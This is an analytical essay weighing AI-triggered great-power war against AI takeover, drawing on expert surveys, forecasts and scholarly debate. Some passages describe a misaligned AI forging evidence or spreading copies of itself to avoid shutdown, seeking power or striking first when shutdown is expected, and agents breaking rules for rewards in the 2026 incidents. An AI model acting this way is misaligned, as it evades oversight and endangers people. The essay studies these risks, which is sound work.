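A government or donor deciding what to work on should count by removable cause, because this shows how much safer the world would be without each cause. Ord counted great-power war this way when he called it a risk factor. But each share holds only if everything else stays the same. Ending the rivalry would save 4 points today but nothing once misalignment is solved, so it would be wrong to expect doing both to save 10 points. The shares also leave out cost. If a million dollars could remove either 1% of the rivalry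 or 0.01% of the misalignment, rivalry would be the better target despite its smaller share.

The Shapley value is useful when the parts have to add up to the whole, as in a pie chart or an agreement about who should pay for a shared problem. It doesn't predict the effect of any policy. Rivalry gets 2 points, but removing it would lower the risk by either 4 points or 0. The shares also depend on how the causes are divided. Suppose we split rivalry into competition between countries and competition between companies, and that either would be enough to raise the risk to 6%. Each then gets about 0.7 points, and misalignment rises from 4 points to about 4.7, even though the danger is the same.

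Most takeovers hastened by rivalry would happen without any fighting, so none of the shares in the table isolates the contribution of war. To estimate it, suppose that the chance of takeover is 6% if no AI-triggered war breaks out and 12% if one does. AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war, so wartime recklessness adds 0.3 points to the risk of takeover. With the 0.05 points of direct loss, war is responsible for 0.35 points out of 6.35, or about 5.5%. That is seven times war's share when catastrophes are counted by final event, but far below the 67% for rivalry as a whole. The 67% would overstate the danger from great-power war because it mostly counts peacetime racing.

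### When misalignment causes the war

A misaligned AI could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Lukas Gloor, a researcher who imagined an AI sending its source code to foreign governments with "the promise of helping them attain world domination". The country that built the AI might then bomb the computers running the copies, and a government that had accepted a copy might fight back. An AI might also forge evidence of an attack so that people would be too busy fighting each other to shut it down.

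A count by final event would record a war if people stopped the AI but millions died in the fighting. If the AI won, it would record a takeover, with the fighting as one step. A count by removable cause would hold misalignment fully responsible in both cases, unless the governments would have trusted each other under better circumstances, in which case rivalry would share the responsibility.

Preventing wars provoked by misaligned AI could add to the value of alignment research, even for someone who worries only about war. In the worked example, AI-triggered wars cause 50 million expected deaths. If, for illustration, misaligned systems provoked a fifth of those wars, solving misalignment would prevent 10 million of the deaths, as well as those from takeover. Today's AI agents have broken into computer networks without being told to, but none is known to have tried to start a war.

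### When war prevents a takeover

War gets a negative entry in the accounts if it prevents more takeovers than it causes. In the earlier example, war halved a 2% chance of later takeover, which only offset its direct risk of permanent loss. If rivalry has raised the chance of takeover to 6%, halving it removes 3 percentage points. With a 5% chance of such a war, this prevents 0.15 points of takeover risk. The war's direct risk of permanent loss adds back 0.05 points, so its entry is −0.10 points. Without AI-triggered wars, the total risk of permanent loss would be slightly higher, at 6% instead of 5.9%.

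The entry for deaths is still positive, because the wars cause 50 million expected deaths and prevent takeovers that would have caused 12 million, a net increase of 38 million.

The threat of war could have a similar effect without anyone fighting. If mutual assured AI malfunction worked as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope, fear of sabotage would slow both countries down. Rivalry would then prevent some takeovers while causing others, and the 4 points in the example would be the net effect.

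Taken literally, a negative entry means that a war certain to happen would look beneficial to someone who cared only about permanent loss. In this example, the war would remove 3 points of takeover risk and add only 1 point of its own. But a treaty that slowed AI by the same amount would remove the 3 points without killing a billion people. The war's benefit would disappear if survivors were less careful with AI, as Cotton-Barratt expects. For example, if the later chance of takeover rose to 9%, war's entry would be +0.2 points.

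## Why do security analysts and alignment researchers rank the two dangers differently?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, usually see takeover as the greater danger. People who study war tend to worry more about what governments will do with AI. But some people in each group share the other group's worries, and a person's ranking can depend on which harms they count.

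### What the surveys found

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on how AI researchers compare the two dangers. The survey went to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The options were an AI-triggered war, deliberate misuse of AI, three different ways of losing control of it, and anything else.

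Survey respondents rated the scenarios roughly equally likely overall, according to a comment on the survey's LessWrong page. Three of the six options described loss of control and only one described war, so this result puts loss of control about three times as high as war. An exactly even split would give loss of control 50% and war about 17%.

The overall result hides strong disagreement among individual researchers about which scenarios were likely. Clarke and his co-authors also mostly approached organisations that study the risks of AI, so they would have missed many people who think such a catastrophe is far-fetched. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. In an earlier survey of 550 people, described in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe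 at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast several kinds of disaster. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers offered prizes and had specialists talk to superforecasters, hoping their forecasts would converge. The forecasts barely converged, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

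| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' ranking of nuclear weapons and AI depended on how bad the disaster had to be. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

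In the last column, AI specialists gave the AI figures and nuclear specialists gave the nuclear ones, so it doesn't show how any specialist ranked the two dangers. Both groups saw more danger in their own subject than superforecasters did, perhaps because they know more about it or because people who fear something are more likely to study it.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT's release. The nuclear figures also include wars that have nothing to do with AI. Neither survey asked security analysts and alignment researchers to divide the total risk from AI between war and takeover, so we have to judge how much the two groups disagree mostly from what individuals have written.

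Security analysts don't all put war first. Fearon, for example, worries more about terrorists using AI. Krasodomski, who writes for the think tank Chatham House, wants people to take Anthropic's recent warning about AI seriously, but adds in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that the warning shouldn't become an excuse for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with China.

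### Is superintelligence too vague to plan for?

Most arguments that AI could take over start with an AI far more capable than people. In his chapter for RAND, Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define such an AI, since by hypothesis we can't currently conceive of it, and he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own leaders with so much power. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do, and he approaches nuclear deterrence this way.

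Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that such estimates have since moved much earlier.

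Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss takeover, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely takeover is. Someone who had never heard of viruses couldn't have estimated the risk of biological warfare either. The reply also doesn't undermine most of Fearon's chapter. He says his arguments don't depend critically on when AGI or superintelligence arrives, and his conclusion about nuclear deterrence could be right even if takeover were likely.

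Fearon also never says that takeover is less dangerous than war. In discussing a RAND list of five security problems that AGI could cause, he writes that he has no "considered views" on one of them, the emergence of artificial entities that threaten the world through their own agency. His chapter is therefore poor evidence that security experts have examined the risk of takeover and rejected it.

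Both sides accept that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Rendall and his co-authors compare people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon takes this uncertainty as a reason to start with problems that policy can address, while Rendall and his co-authors conclude from it that the main question is whether people would stay in control at all.

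### Forecasts without a precedent

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said that the risks from today's models were low and that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Financial Express's *AI could kill all humans*.

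Atalan, who studies how AI models advise governments in crises, dismissed the 10% figure. The Romanian news site Digi24 reports in *„Cine câștigă în domeniul IA, câștigă totul”* that researchers who disputed the figure saw no sufficiently solid analysis behind it. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), RAND's Michael Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

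The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that the predictions are too far apart for us to learn much about the world from them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her comparison of two forecasts from 2023. In one, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The other, from the tournament, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The differences in date and outcome probably can't explain an 80-fold gap.

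People who study war do have more evidence, since they can count past wars, read the records of crises and learn from false alarms. But great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, and the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues also disagreed widely about nuclear catastrophe. Anyone who considers AI forecasts worthless because experts disagree should at least be suspicious of nuclear forecasts too. Fearon himself says that military forecasts are generally about events for which there are no real test data.

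A long record can also create false confidence. Rendall and his co-authors consider nuclear deterrence nearly certain to fail eventually, but they think governments have become complacent because it hasn't failed so far. The absence of an AI takeover is even weaker evidence of safety, because no one has yet built an AI that most researchers worried about a takeover think could carry one out.

A risk can be large even when the forecast behind it is doubtful. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Suppose a sceptic gives his reasoning a one in ten chance of being right and thinks the risk is otherwise zero. The sceptic should then put the chance of extinction at 1%, which means 80 million expected deaths, compared with 50 million from war in the worked example. The sceptic should rank war first only if more than about 94% sure that Hubinger is wrong.

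This reasoning has limits, because anyone can invent a disaster and claim a one in ten chance of being right. We need some reason to believe each step that leads to the disaster. Rendall and his co-authors quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on AI systems that seek power and found it hard to be extremely confident either that they pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

### Will governments stay in control?

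According to AI Frontiers, the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on decisions about politics and war. On this view, AI can change what leaders know and how quickly they act, but leaders still make the decisions. Anyone who expects that to continue will naturally worry more about war than about an AI takeover.

Rendall and his co-authors think that any analysis of an AI race that ignores loss of control is drastically incomplete. A country might use superintelligence to dominate all the others, but if it lost control of the AI, the AI could end up in charge instead.

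Alignment researchers make part of their case in terms that security analysts already use. Neorealists, a well-known school of international relations, argue that states seek power because they need it to survive and pursue their other aims. An AI might seek power for similar reasons, whatever its goals were. If people planned to shut down an AI before it became too strong, and the AI expected this, each side might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Two governments with vulnerable nuclear forces face much the same problem.

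The comparison with states is only suggestive, because engineers choose how to train an AI and can test it before release, and nobody designs or tests states this way. But an analyst who expects states to seek power almost regardless of their leaders' intentions should have a reason to expect AI to be different.

The hacking incidents of 2026 haven't settled the matter, because people interpret them differently. The Los Angeles Times column says the AI systems were still under human control, but that the people in charge had encouraged their behaviour and stopped watching. Rendall and his co-authors cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get rewards. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom the column quotes, would probably object to "knowingly", because she believes words like "thinking" and "understanding" often mislead people about computers.

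Both accounts could be true. Careless developers may have given the agents a reason to break the rules, and the agents then broke them. Takeover risk depends on whether more careful developers could prevent such rule-breaking in much more capable systems. If they could, the incidents are mainly a warning about negligence.

### What each field overlooks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that nuclear instability is an "underrepresented" catastrophic risk from AI. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm, so preventive war and takeover both qualify. They also list people using obedient AI to seize power, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems.

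They point out that solving alignment would remove only the danger of takeover by misaligned AI, and could make some of the other dangers worse. A government might hesitate to build a superintelligence that could turn on it, but be eager to build one it trusted to obey. Its rivals would then have more reason to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposite gap in their later article with Rendall. Scholars of international relations have focused overwhelmingly on narrow AI, which can do only specific kinds of task, and have paid much less attention to AGI. The two papers share two authors, so these observations don't come independently from the two fields.

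However, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that many of the scenarios existential-risk researchers discuss assume at least human-level AI, and argues that they should consider weaker systems too. Slovic and Lin's warning about current AI and nuclear war also supports considering weaker systems.

Research on AI risk does cover war. It was one of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey, which covered those that researchers had discussed most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It identifies international security as one of four problem areas, and some of the works in that area treat great-power conflict as a risk from AI. The claim that war is underrepresented must therefore mean that it gets less attention than it deserves, and how much it deserves depends partly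 on how dangerous one thinks it is.

Neglect also doesn't make a danger any bigger. A researcher can have good reason to work on war because one more person might achieve more in a less crowded field, and still believe that takeover is the greater threat.

### Which disagreements change the ranking?

In the worked example, AI-triggered war accounts for 50 million expected deaths and a 0.05% risk of permanent loss. Takeover has a 2% chance and ranks higher on both measures. The table shows how far that chance would have to fall for war to rank above it.

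| Chance of takeover | Causes more expected deaths | Causes more risk of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.6% | Takeover | Takeover |
| 0.05% to 0.6% | War | Takeover |
| Below 0.05% | War | War |

Whether one counts deaths or permanent loss changes the ranking only in the middle row. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance will rank it first on either measure, and so will someone who gives it a 1% chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts, at least in principle.

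Doubts about different facts have different effects. Suppose the 2% comes from a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 10% chance that people then lose control of it. Suppose also that fear of a rival's superintelligence accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points that AI adds to the chance of war, and that causes such as false warnings and hasty decisions account for the other 2.

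| View | Chance of takeover | Added chance of war | Expected deaths from takeover | Expected deaths from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 5 points | 160 million | 50 million |
| Superintelligence is only a quarter as likely, and leaders know it | 0.5% | 2.75 points | 40 million | 27.5 million |
| Superintelligence is only a quarter as likely, but leaders still fear it | 0.5% | 5 points | 40 million | 50 million |
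| Superintelligence is as likely as before, but people are four times better at keeping control | 0.5% | 5 points | 40 million | 50 million |

In the second row, doubt that superintelligence will arrive also reduces the fear that leads to war, so doubt alone isn't enough to put war above takeover. War ranks higher if leaders fear a superintelligence that probably won't arrive, or if people can control one but still fight over it. Takeover remains the larger risk of permanent loss in all four rows.

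Evidence could help with these factual questions. Progress in AI will show whether superintelligence is getting closer, and incidents will show how well developers control their systems. But the evidence may come slowly. Hubinger and the sceptics both think today's models pose little risk, so another year without a disaster would hardly favour either side.

Clearer evidence might not lead them to agree quickly either. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that advanced AI will escape control at 5%, and an alignment researcher puts it at 50%. Both then see an incident that they consider twice as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't. The sceptic should move to about 10% and the researcher to 67%, so they would still disagree about the main question despite reading the evidence in the same way.

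No experiment can settle how much weight future generations deserve, or whether a danger later this century should compete for attention with harm happening now. The Los Angeles Times column argues that warnings about extinction distract from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Ord, by contrast, cares about everything humanity could still achieve. Véliz raises a question of fairness, because the people deciding how much risk to take with AI are not the ones who bear most of it.

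The time horizon can also make a large difference. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 (0.5% against 0.01%), but only about twice as likely by 2100. Someone who cared mainly about the next few years had a strong reason to rank nuclear war first. But a short horizon doesn't always favour war. Hubinger's forecast covers only the next decade, and a 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, 16 times the expected deaths from war in the worked example.
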